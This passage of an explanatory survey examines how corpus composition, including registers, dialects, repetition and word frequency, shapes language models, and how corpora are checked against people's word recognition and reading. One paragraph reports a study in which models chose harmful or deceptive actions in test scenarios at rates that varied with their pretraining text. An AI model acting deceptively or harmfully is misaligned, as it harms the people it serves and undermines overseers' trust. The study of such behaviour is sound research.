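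A trained model's behaviour can also show roughly which sources its corpus favoured, but not their exact shares. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* describes a small model trained on a collection in which researchers had raised the share of code-related sources from 18.9% to 75.6%. They then estimated the mixture from how well the model predicted each source. The estimate correctly gave more weight to code, but it was only about a fifth closer to the true weights than the collection's original proportions were.

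### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues ran the most direct test of what registers contribute by training a separate model on each register in the HPLT web corpus. Every model had about 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, with some text repeated where a register had less. They trained another model on an unsorted sample of the corpus, which kept the registers in the proportions the crawl had produced. They then combined the more successful registers in equal parts, adding one at a time.

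Myntti and colleagues scored the models on nine multiple-choice tests of science, general knowledge and common sense. One of these, MMLU, covers 57 subjects. They counted it as a single test, but also published averages in which each subject counts separately.

| Training text | Average, MMLU as one test | Average, MMLU as 57 tests |
|---|---|---|
| How-to, descriptive and opinion | 47.5% | 33.2% |
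| The same plus narrative | 47.2% | 32.0% |
| The same plus narrative and discussion | 46.4% | 32.5% |
| The same plus narrative, discussion and speech | 46.5% | 32.5% |
| Unsorted mix | 45.7% | 32.8% |
| Opinion | 44.7% | 31.8% |
| How-to and instructions | 44.7% | 29.4% |
| Narrative | 44.1% | 29.7% |
| Informational description | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% | 29.8% |
| Spoken | 42.2% | 30.4% |
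| Informational persuasion | 39.3% | 27.7% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% | 28.1% |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8% | 27.1% |

In the first column, the unsorted mix scored higher than any register alone, so variety helped. But the best combination beat the unsorted mix by almost two points, and also beat FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus, which scored 46.6%. Half of the best combination was how-to text, either alone or on pages that also counted as informational, although how-to text is only about 3.5% of the tokens in the nine registers. The crawl's proportions were therefore not the best ones for these tests.

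Myntti and colleagues report that scores dropped when they added discussion and speech, but almost all of the drop came with discussion, and adding speech afterwards changed the score by only 0.1 points. Both mixtures still beat the unsorted one. In the second column, adding discussion to the mixture with narrative raised the score by half a point, and a model trained only on informational description beat every mixture in the table. The first column is the fairer summary, since otherwise 57 of the 65 scores would come from one exam. But the drop depends on how the tests are averaged, so it is weak evidence against conversational text, particularly with only one model for each dataset.

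The registers differed more on individual tests than on average. The how-to model beat almost all the others at judging how to do physical tasks and at choosing the sensible ending for a paragraph, but was among the worst on MMLU. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations but barely better than guessing on the harder science questions. The model trained on news, a subtype of narrative, did badly on average (41.8%) but better on MMLU, which includes politics and business.

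Myntti and colleagues point out that their tests put some registers at a disadvantage. None of the nine measures anything a model might learn from song lyrics, so the bottom score for lyrics doesn't show that they are useless. A model trained on interviews might also be better at following who is answering whom, or at understanding a reply like "not really, no", and none of the tests would detect it. A developer can learn from the experiment which registers help a small model pass exams, but not which ones help it understand people talking.

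### Formal and informal Québec French

Tests written for one variety of a language avoid part of this problem. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* trained nine existing models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 30 million more tokens of text from Québec, either all formal (literature, Wikipedia and a newspaper) or all informal (forums, social media and transcribed speech).

The models then had to choose the meanings of 4,633 expressions used in Québec and 4,938 standard French ones, with ten options for each. Informal text lowered the Québec scores of eight of the nine models, with an average drop of 4.0 points across all nine. It raised every model's standard French score, by an average of 5.0 points. Formal text raised Québec scores by 1.2 points on average and left standard French scores almost unchanged. Most of that Québec gain came from one small French-English model, CroissantLLM,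 which improved by 8.2 points. Grammar scores hardly changed with either kind of text.

Training on Québec forums probably makes a model worse at Québec expressions because the expressions on the test appear mainly in other texts. When the researchers removed literature from CroissantLLM's mix and replaced it with other sources, the model's score fell from 33.7% to 28.3%, close to the 27.5% it had started with. Removing Wikipedia, which was twice as large, made no difference. The literature consists of older works in the public domain, and the researchers suggest that it preserves the traditional expressions on the test. If so, the test partly measures knowledge of older literary vocabulary, and a model could score badly on it while still understanding how people in Montreal write today.

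The informal condition was also narrow. Of its 30 million tokens, 20 million came from a single web forum and only 0.7 million from transcribed speech, so the result is weak evidence of what the models would have learned from everyday conversation.

Proportions made a difference for CroissantLLM, but mostly at the bottom of the range:

| Share of formal text | Score on Québec expressions |
|---|---|
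| 100% | 35.7% |
| 75% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 33.7% |
| 25% | 32.2% |
| 0% | 28.2% |

Raising the share of formal text from zero to a quarter gained 4.0 points, and raising it from a quarter to all of the text gained only another 3.5. This is consistent with a modest share of a register preventing most of the harm of leaving it out. Doubling the amount of text, with half of it formal, added just 0.1 points.

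The gains came with losses that an average score would hide. CroissantLLM's score on a French reading comprehension test fell from 56.2% to 37.7% after training on the formal text, although that test has only 178 questions. When the researchers replaced half of a mixed Québec corpus with standard French, the score recovered to 50.1% and performance on Québec expressions did not decline.

Larger models gained little, and the two that began with the best Québec scores got worse. The researchers froze the original models and trained only a small set of added parameters, so the results may understate how much the models could learn from the text. They tested only understanding, so the study doesn't show whether the models would write more like people in Québec.

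### How often a model must see something

A register's weight also determines how many times a model is trained on the facts, words and constructions that occur mainly in that register. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured the effect of repetition using invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They wrote many paraphrases of each of 2,048 facts and inserted them into the training text at controlled rates, up to 1,000 times per fact. Models that had not been trained on a fact answered questions about it at chance level. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

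Observational evidence supports this. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares how often facts occur in the training corpus of OLMo, an earlier model in the family that includes Olmo 3, with how well the model recalls them at six points during training. The logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicted recall early in training, and the relationship grew stronger later.

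If a model's learning of a fact grows with the logarithm of how often the fact appears in training, this favours giving small registers a larger share of the corpus. If a developer raised a register from 1% of the corpus to 10% and cut the largest one from 90% to 81%, each fact found only in the small register would appear ten times as often, and each fact found only in the large one would appear 10% less often. On a logarithmic scale, the gain per fact is about 22 times the loss. The change is therefore worthwhile unless the large register has more than about 22 times as many facts worth learning, or the developer has to reach 10% by repeating the same few texts.

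Model size matters even more than frequency. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 models of known size, they fitted this curve:

quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀P + 0.46·log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The formula gives a model with 8 billion parameters a score of 0.26 on a topic with 1.2 million works, such as climate change, and 0.04 on one with 32 works. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the scores are 0.81 and 0.35.

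Making a model ten times larger has the same effect in the formula as making a topic about 1,650 times more common (10 to the power 1.48/0.46). A developer who can afford a much bigger model therefore has less need to get the proportions right, though the gap between common and rare topics remains. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 scholarly works. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation. Smith and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so they used the number of scholarly works as a stand-in for how often a topic appears in it.

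A model needs fewer examples to learn grammar than to learn facts, because many different sentences can teach it the same pattern. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) traces how models come to process two kinds of sentence. Embedded questions ("I know what she bought") are common, and the models' mechanism for them was close to its final state by training step 4,000. Pseudo-clefts ("What she bought was a hat") are rarer, and the mechanism for them was still developing at step 10,000. The models ended up using the same mechanism for both.

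Fixed phrases are harder to learn, because a model can't infer them from other sentences. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) examined a 100-million-word corpus that contains "much less" 765 times and "let alone" 439 times, and found that models' grasp of the two phrases varied with the make-up of their training corpora. Models trained on roughly as much language as a person hears learn where "let alone" can go in a sentence but not what it means, according to *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025). For example, "He can't boil an egg, let alone bake a cake" implies that baking a cake is harder. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that models can learn such meanings too. At the same rate, a corpus of 15 trillion words would have about 66 million examples of "let alone", so a shortage of examples is a problem only for phrases from a register or dialect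 with very little text.

Rare words can also make a model less reliable with grammar it already knows. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether seven models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. On one set of passives, they chose correctly 80.4% of the time when the words were common and 65.8% when they were very rare. Rarity made almost no difference on sentences like "She broke the vase", where the verb means causing something to happen. The paper interprets this as an interaction between words and constructions, not simply a loss of grammar.

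Gaber and colleagues also tested whether models transfer facts from one language to another, as people who defend corpora dominated by English often assume. In a small model trained on equal amounts of English and Arabic, reading a fact in one language was worth only 0.9% as much as reading it in the language of the question, so it would take about 110 documents in the other language to match one in the same language. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it was worth 5.9% as much. No facts transferred even between two copies of English with separate sets of tokens, so differences in grammar or culture were not the cause.

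Replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary raised the figure to 12.6%, still far from full sharing. Much larger models may do better, but the result weakens the idea that a model can learn chemistry in English and needs only enough Gujarati to express it. A language's share of the corpus seems to matter directly for factual knowledge.

### What survives later training

Developers who turn a pretrained model into a chatbot usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. They may then use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

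Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten families of open models through pretraining, fine-tuning and preference tuning. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and in varieties such as British English, African American English and Singlish, then measured how far the replies took on the features of each request. A score of 1 means replies to the two versions differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all. For British spelling, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored 0.17 after pretraining, 0.12 after fine-tuning and 0.06 after preference tuning. For African American English, its score began at 0.02 and fell to almost 0.

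Kou and colleagues' finished model could still write in African American English, however. When asked to reply in the dialect, it used the dialect's features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with 0.9% by default. In terms of Bayes' rule, later training had mostly changed the prior and left much of what the model had learned about the dialect in place. The models in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* behaved similarly. After further training on only good examples, they produced almost nothing unwanted by default, but prompts designed to bring out the unwanted behaviour still did so. The strength of this effect depended on how the researchers had spread the bad examples over pretraining, although the total amount was the same.

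Proportions also matter in the data used for later training. Kou and colleagues' programs could recognise dialect features in only 0.81% of the prompts in OLMo-2's preference data. The team added pairs that rewarded replies in the user's dialect, but these had no effect even at 14% of the data. At 33% the model began to match its users' dialect, but it also used dialect in replies to people who had written in standard English. A small share was therefore not enough at this stage, unlike in pretraining. The team got better results with pairs that also penalised using too much dialect or using it with the wrong people.

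Some effects of the pretraining mixture persist through later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models that had different pretraining text but identical later training. A model given extra text about AI systems that behave well chose harmful or deceptive actions in 9% of tests, compared with 34% for a model whose pretraining text was unchanged. But extra text about AI systems behaving badly also led to fewer bad choices after later training, so developers can't assume that giving a kind of text more weight will make the finished model act more like the examples in it.

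Later training also makes a model's answers more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) asked 13 versions of Olmo 3 for 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version that reasons step by step kept 38% of the original model's diversity, and the version that answers directly kept 34%. Models that went through reinforcement learning alone kept 93%.

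Most of the reasoning version's loss of variety came during fine-tuning, when it trained on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The direct version continued from that point with examples from a wider range of sources and recovered some of the variety, then lost it again in preference tuning. So even if a developer carefully balances six trillion tokens of pretraining text, fine-tuning on a much smaller set of answers from two models can remove most of the variety.

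Part of this loss is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. Stories have no correct answer. The trained models' stories beat the original model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but they resembled one another much more. Word choice stayed varied while the content narrowed, so counting different words would have missed the change.

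*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared text from several models with human text in five registers, using 67 linguistic features. In four of the registers, the models generally varied less than people did. In conversation, they varied more than the speakers in the Spoken BNC2014. Biber observed that real conversations are linguistically much alike, so this extra variety also fails to match human usage.

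## Testing corpora against people's word knowledge and reading

Váradi's circle prevents anyone from checking a corpus against the make-up of the language, because nobody knows that make-up. Psychologists can instead check a corpus against people, without knowing in advance how much of English is conversation. Adults have heard and read their language for decades, and this experience affects how fast they recognise a word and which other words it brings to mind. If a corpus resembles what people hear and read, its statistics should predict these responses.

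### Familiarity, association and synonyms

In *Using Collections of Human Language Intuitions to Measure Corpus Representativeness*, Rapp (2014) turned this idea into a score from 0 to 100 and applied it to five corpora. The Brown corpus and the British National Corpus were balanced. The other three were 300 million words of Wikipedia, 4 billion words of news agency reports, and the crawl of about 2 billion words from British websites that Sharoff later studied.

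The score is the average of three measures, one of which is based on familiarity. Psychologists had asked people to rate the familiarity of words from 1 to 7, and "breakfast" got 6.6 while "loquacity" got 1.4. In the Brown corpus, "breakfast" occurs 53 times and "loquacity" once. Rapp calculated the correlation between the ratings of 4,918 words and the logarithms of their frequencies in a corpus, then multiplied it by 100.

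The second measure compares a corpus with people's word associations. In an older experiment, about 100 British students wrote down the first word that came to mind for each of 8,400 words. For "above", 59 wrote "below". Rapp's program looked at the ten words on either side of every "above" in a corpus and ranked the words that appeared there more often than chance would predict. A corpus got credit if the students' most common answer was among its top ten. In the British National Corpus, "below" ranked first.

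The third measure is relatedness. The program had to pick a word's synonym from four options in each of 4,050 questions, which Rapp made from an 1896 dictionary of synonyms. It chose the option whose neighbouring words in the corpus were most like those of the word in the question. Guessing would score 25%.

Every corpus scored higher as Rapp used more of it, and balance helped as well. At a million words, Brown and the first million words of the British National Corpus were the top two on all three measures. At 100 million words, the British National Corpus did best. The news reports came last at almost every size, as Rapp had predicted, because they concentrate on subjects like politics and sport.

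The ranking depends on the choice of questions, though. The British crawl beat Wikipedia on familiarity and association but lost on synonyms. Rapp attributes the loss to the old dictionary's many rare words, which an encyclopedia is more likely to contain. The method also assumes that people's intuitions come from the statistics of the language they have met, which Rapp concedes is controversial.

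### Film subtitles

Psychologists care which corpus is best because they need word frequencies to design experiments. For 40 years many of them used counts from the Brown corpus. In *Moving beyond Kucera and Francis* (2009), Brysbaert and New compared those counts with five alternatives, including a new one based on the subtitles of 8,388 American films and television episodes, 51 million words in all. They argued that most people who take part in psychology experiments watch more television than they read.

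The test was lexical decision, in which a person sees a string of letters and presses a button to say whether it is a word. People respond faster to words they meet often. For 2,406 one-syllable words, the table shows how much of the variation in response times word length and each corpus's word frequencies together explained.

| Corpus | Millions of words | Young adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
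| Brown | 1 | 31.8% | 23.8% |
| British National Corpus, written part | 88 | 34.8% | 26.8% |
| Internet discussion groups | over 130 | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Celex (mostly written texts) | 17.9 | 37.0% | 28.4% |
| Schoolbooks | 17 | 38.8% | 30.1% |
| Film and television subtitles | 51 | 42.2% | 29.3% |

The subtitles explained 42.2% of the variance in young adults' times, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65 between predicted and actual times, compared with 0.56 for Brown. The subtitles also predicted the times better than two larger corpora, one of them more than twice their size. Brown made "strode", "whig" and "daunt" look too common and "dad", "cute", "bike" and "pal" too rare.

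The advantage is smaller for English as a whole. Over 31,201 words of all lengths, the discussion groups explained 63.4% of the variation, the subtitles 62.3% and Brown 57.7%. Film dialogue has few long words, so the subtitles did much better on three-letter words (51% against 38% for the discussion groups) and much worse on 13-letter words (30% against 39%).

When Brysbaert and New used increasingly large parts of the British National Corpus, the explained variation rose from 51.3% at one million words to 56.4% at 16 million, then stayed level up to 88 million. A million words were enough for common words, but rare ones needed at least 16 million. Brysbaert and New concluded that above about 30 million words, the kind of language in a corpus matters more than its size. These findings apply to counts of single words. Rapp's association and synonym scores were still rising in much larger corpora,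 because pairs of words occur less often than single words.

Nearly all film dialogue is scripted, unlike conversation. *Beyond Film Subtitles* (Nohejl, Hudi and colleagues, 2025) compared film subtitles with 171 million words of subtitles from YouTube videos. In English, word frequency correlated with response time at −0.633 for the American film subtitles, −0.627 for YouTube, −0.548 for the spoken part of the British National Corpus and −0.540 for Wikipedia. The correlations are negative because people respond faster to frequent words. Film subtitles predicted response times better than recordings of real speech did, but the comparison is unfair because the recordings contain only about 10 million words and come from Britain, while the people tested were American.

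Outside English, film subtitles can be a poor guide to how well people know words. More than 92% of one widely used Spanish subtitle collection is translated from English. In Japanese, word frequencies from a large collection of film subtitles had a correlation of only 0.314 with people's familiarity ratings, compared with 0.466 for Wikipedia and 0.565 for subtitles from Japanese television.

### Whose responses?

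A high score means that a corpus resembles the experience of the people who took the test. In the table, subtitles score clearly highest for young adults, but schoolbooks score slightly higher for older adults. *SUBTLEX-UK* (van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues) found that subtitles from British television predicted British people's response times better than either the American subtitles or the British National Corpus. A corpus tuned to fit American students would therefore represent those students, but not necessarily other English speakers.

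Even for one group, such tests are not sensitive enough to settle the weights. Word frequencies in a large corpus range from one to millions, so the tests use logarithms, which can make the difference between a good mixture and a bad one small. The two mixtures of conversation and academic prose discussed earlier differ nearly threefold in their rate of passives, and few words would shift by much more than that. A threefold change is about half a unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale that spans six or seven. The tests can show that news reports represent everyday English poorly, but not whether conversation should make up 60% or 90% of a corpus.

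### The whelk problem

The words "creasy" and "measly" each occur 63 times in the American subtitles. But "measly" comes from 59 different films and episodes, while every "creasy" comes from a single film about a man called John Creasy. When Brysbaert and New counted how many films contained a word, instead of how often it occurred, they explained another 1 to 3 percentage points of the variation in response times. Much of the gain came from words that are also names, and it shrank when they left those words out.

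A text about whelks, a kind of sea snail, will use the word in nearly every sentence, so one such text can make "whelk" look like a common English word. Kilgarriff called this the "whelk" problem.

Even a corpus with the right proportions of registers can misrepresent how common a word is. Suppose one text in 10,000 is about whelks and no other text mentions them. A corpus of 500 texts, the size of Brown, has a 95% chance of containing no mention of whelks. If it happens to include one whelk text, the word will look 20 times as common as it is. The error depends on the number of texts, so it helps to have many short ones. Brysbaert and New recommend 10 million words from 5,000 sources over 10 million from 100.

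Sharoff's limit on what one text can contribute, which corrects for such bursts, works like this:

counted occurrences = the smaller of c and n × (m + 2.24 × s)

Here c is the number of times the word occurs in the text, n is the text's length in words, m is the word's typical rate, and s measures how much its rate usually varies between texts. Both m and s are calculated only from texts that contain the word, because most words are absent from most texts, and in a way that a few extreme texts barely affect. If m for "whelk" is 1 per 1,000 words and s is 0.5 per 1,000, the limit for a text of 2,000 words is 2,000 × (0.001 + 2.24 × 0.0005), or about four. A text of that length that uses the word 40 times counts as using it about four times.

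Bursts have affected language models. BERT, which Google released in 2018, had a fixed vocabulary made up mostly of the 20,000 or so most frequent words in Wikipedia. By Sharoff's corrected counts, "pomeranian", "prelate" and "italianate" didn't belong in it, and 422 words that were left out, including "bureaucratic" and "prosecute", should have been included.

The correction is a problem for anyone who wants a proportional corpus. Someone who reads a long article about whelks does meet the word 40 times, so a capped count no longer measures how often people meet a word. It comes closer to measuring how widely the word is used, which seems to predict recognition better, possibly because people learn more from encounters spread over time than from many at once.

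### One reader's corpus

If reception weighting means counting what people read, the most exact version would be a separate corpus for each reader. Rapp thought it impractical to record people's language for years. In *Individual corpora predict fast memory retrieval during reading*, Hofmann, Müller and colleagues (2020) recorded the reading of two German men for two months. The men did as much of their personal reading as possible on a tablet that saved images of the screen, and software turned the images into text. This gave one corpus of 486,721 tokens and another of 314,943. The comparison corpus had 1.1 billion tokens of German, mostly from online newspapers, and was more than 2,000 times the size of either man's corpus.

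The team trained a simple model on each corpus to estimate how predictable a word is from its neighbours. They then chose 134 sentences, mostly unchanged from Wikipedia, for which the personal and newspaper models gave unrelated predictions. One to two months after the recording ended, the men read the sentences while a camera tracked their eyes.

| Measure of reading time | Correlation with personal corpus | Correlation with newspaper corpus |
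|---|---|---|
| First look at a word | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| All looks before moving on | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| All looks, including returns | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The men spent less time on words that their own reading made predictable, while none of the newspaper correlations differed significantly from zero. A correlation of −0.12 explains only 1.4% of the variation, but single glances vary so much that even the well-established effect of word frequency is usually about this small.

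This is weak evidence that a small matching corpus beats a huge general one, because there were only two readers. The researchers had also replaced some words in the sentences with ones to which the personal models gave high probability, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured those models. Word counts from the newspapers predicted reading times slightly better than the men's own counts did (−0.13 against −0.10 for all looks before moving on). Any advantage of the personal corpora came from their information about which words go together.

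### Training models on a child's share of words

These tests are all about words, so a corpus could pass them even if it contained far too many passive sentences. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, also tests grammar. Its entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words, because children learn a language from less than that. Large models usually need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

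The competition's standard corpus contains 29 million words of speech addressed to children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles, 15 million of Simple English Wikipedia, and 9 million of other conversation (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Transcribed speech makes up over a third of it, compared with about 1% or less of the English web text that Myntti and Burchell measured.

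In the 2025 BabyLM competition, some models trained on 100 million words came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they were well behind it on tests of understanding. The model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, a 2026 entry, chose the grammatical sentence 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the organisers' baseline and 50% for guessing. The baseline scored 16.9% on a test of keeping track of objects moved between boxes, below the 20% expected from guessing.

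The 2025 organisers also measured how closely the models' behaviour matched people's, for example in how long readers spend on each word and which past tense they give a made-up verb. How well a model predicted reading times had little to do with how much text it was trained on. The highest overall score for human-likeness that Charpentier and colleagues list, 31.5, came from a model trained on 10 million words, while the best model trained on 100 million scored 26.5. One of their tests compares the order in which models and children learn words, but it uses a model's predictions on C4 to determine when the model has learned a word, and C4 consists of web pages that would be unfamiliar to most toddlers.

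Child-directed speech has no reliable advantage as training data over the same amount of other text. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a small 2021 model that learned from 5 million words of child-directed speech and matched a model trained on 30 billion words on one grammar test. But that test uses a limited vocabulary, and models trained only on child-directed speech did much worse at judging which words have similar meanings. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared child-directed speech with equal amounts of Wikipedia text in English, French and German. It found no consistent benefit across two training methods and three grammar tests.

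These comparisons concern what a model can learn from a text, not whether the text resembles a child's experience. Besides speech addressed to them, babies hear a lot of conversation between adults and probably learn from it, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. The BabyLM organisers describe their 2026 corpus as "detoxified", so it presumably leaves out some of what children overhear.
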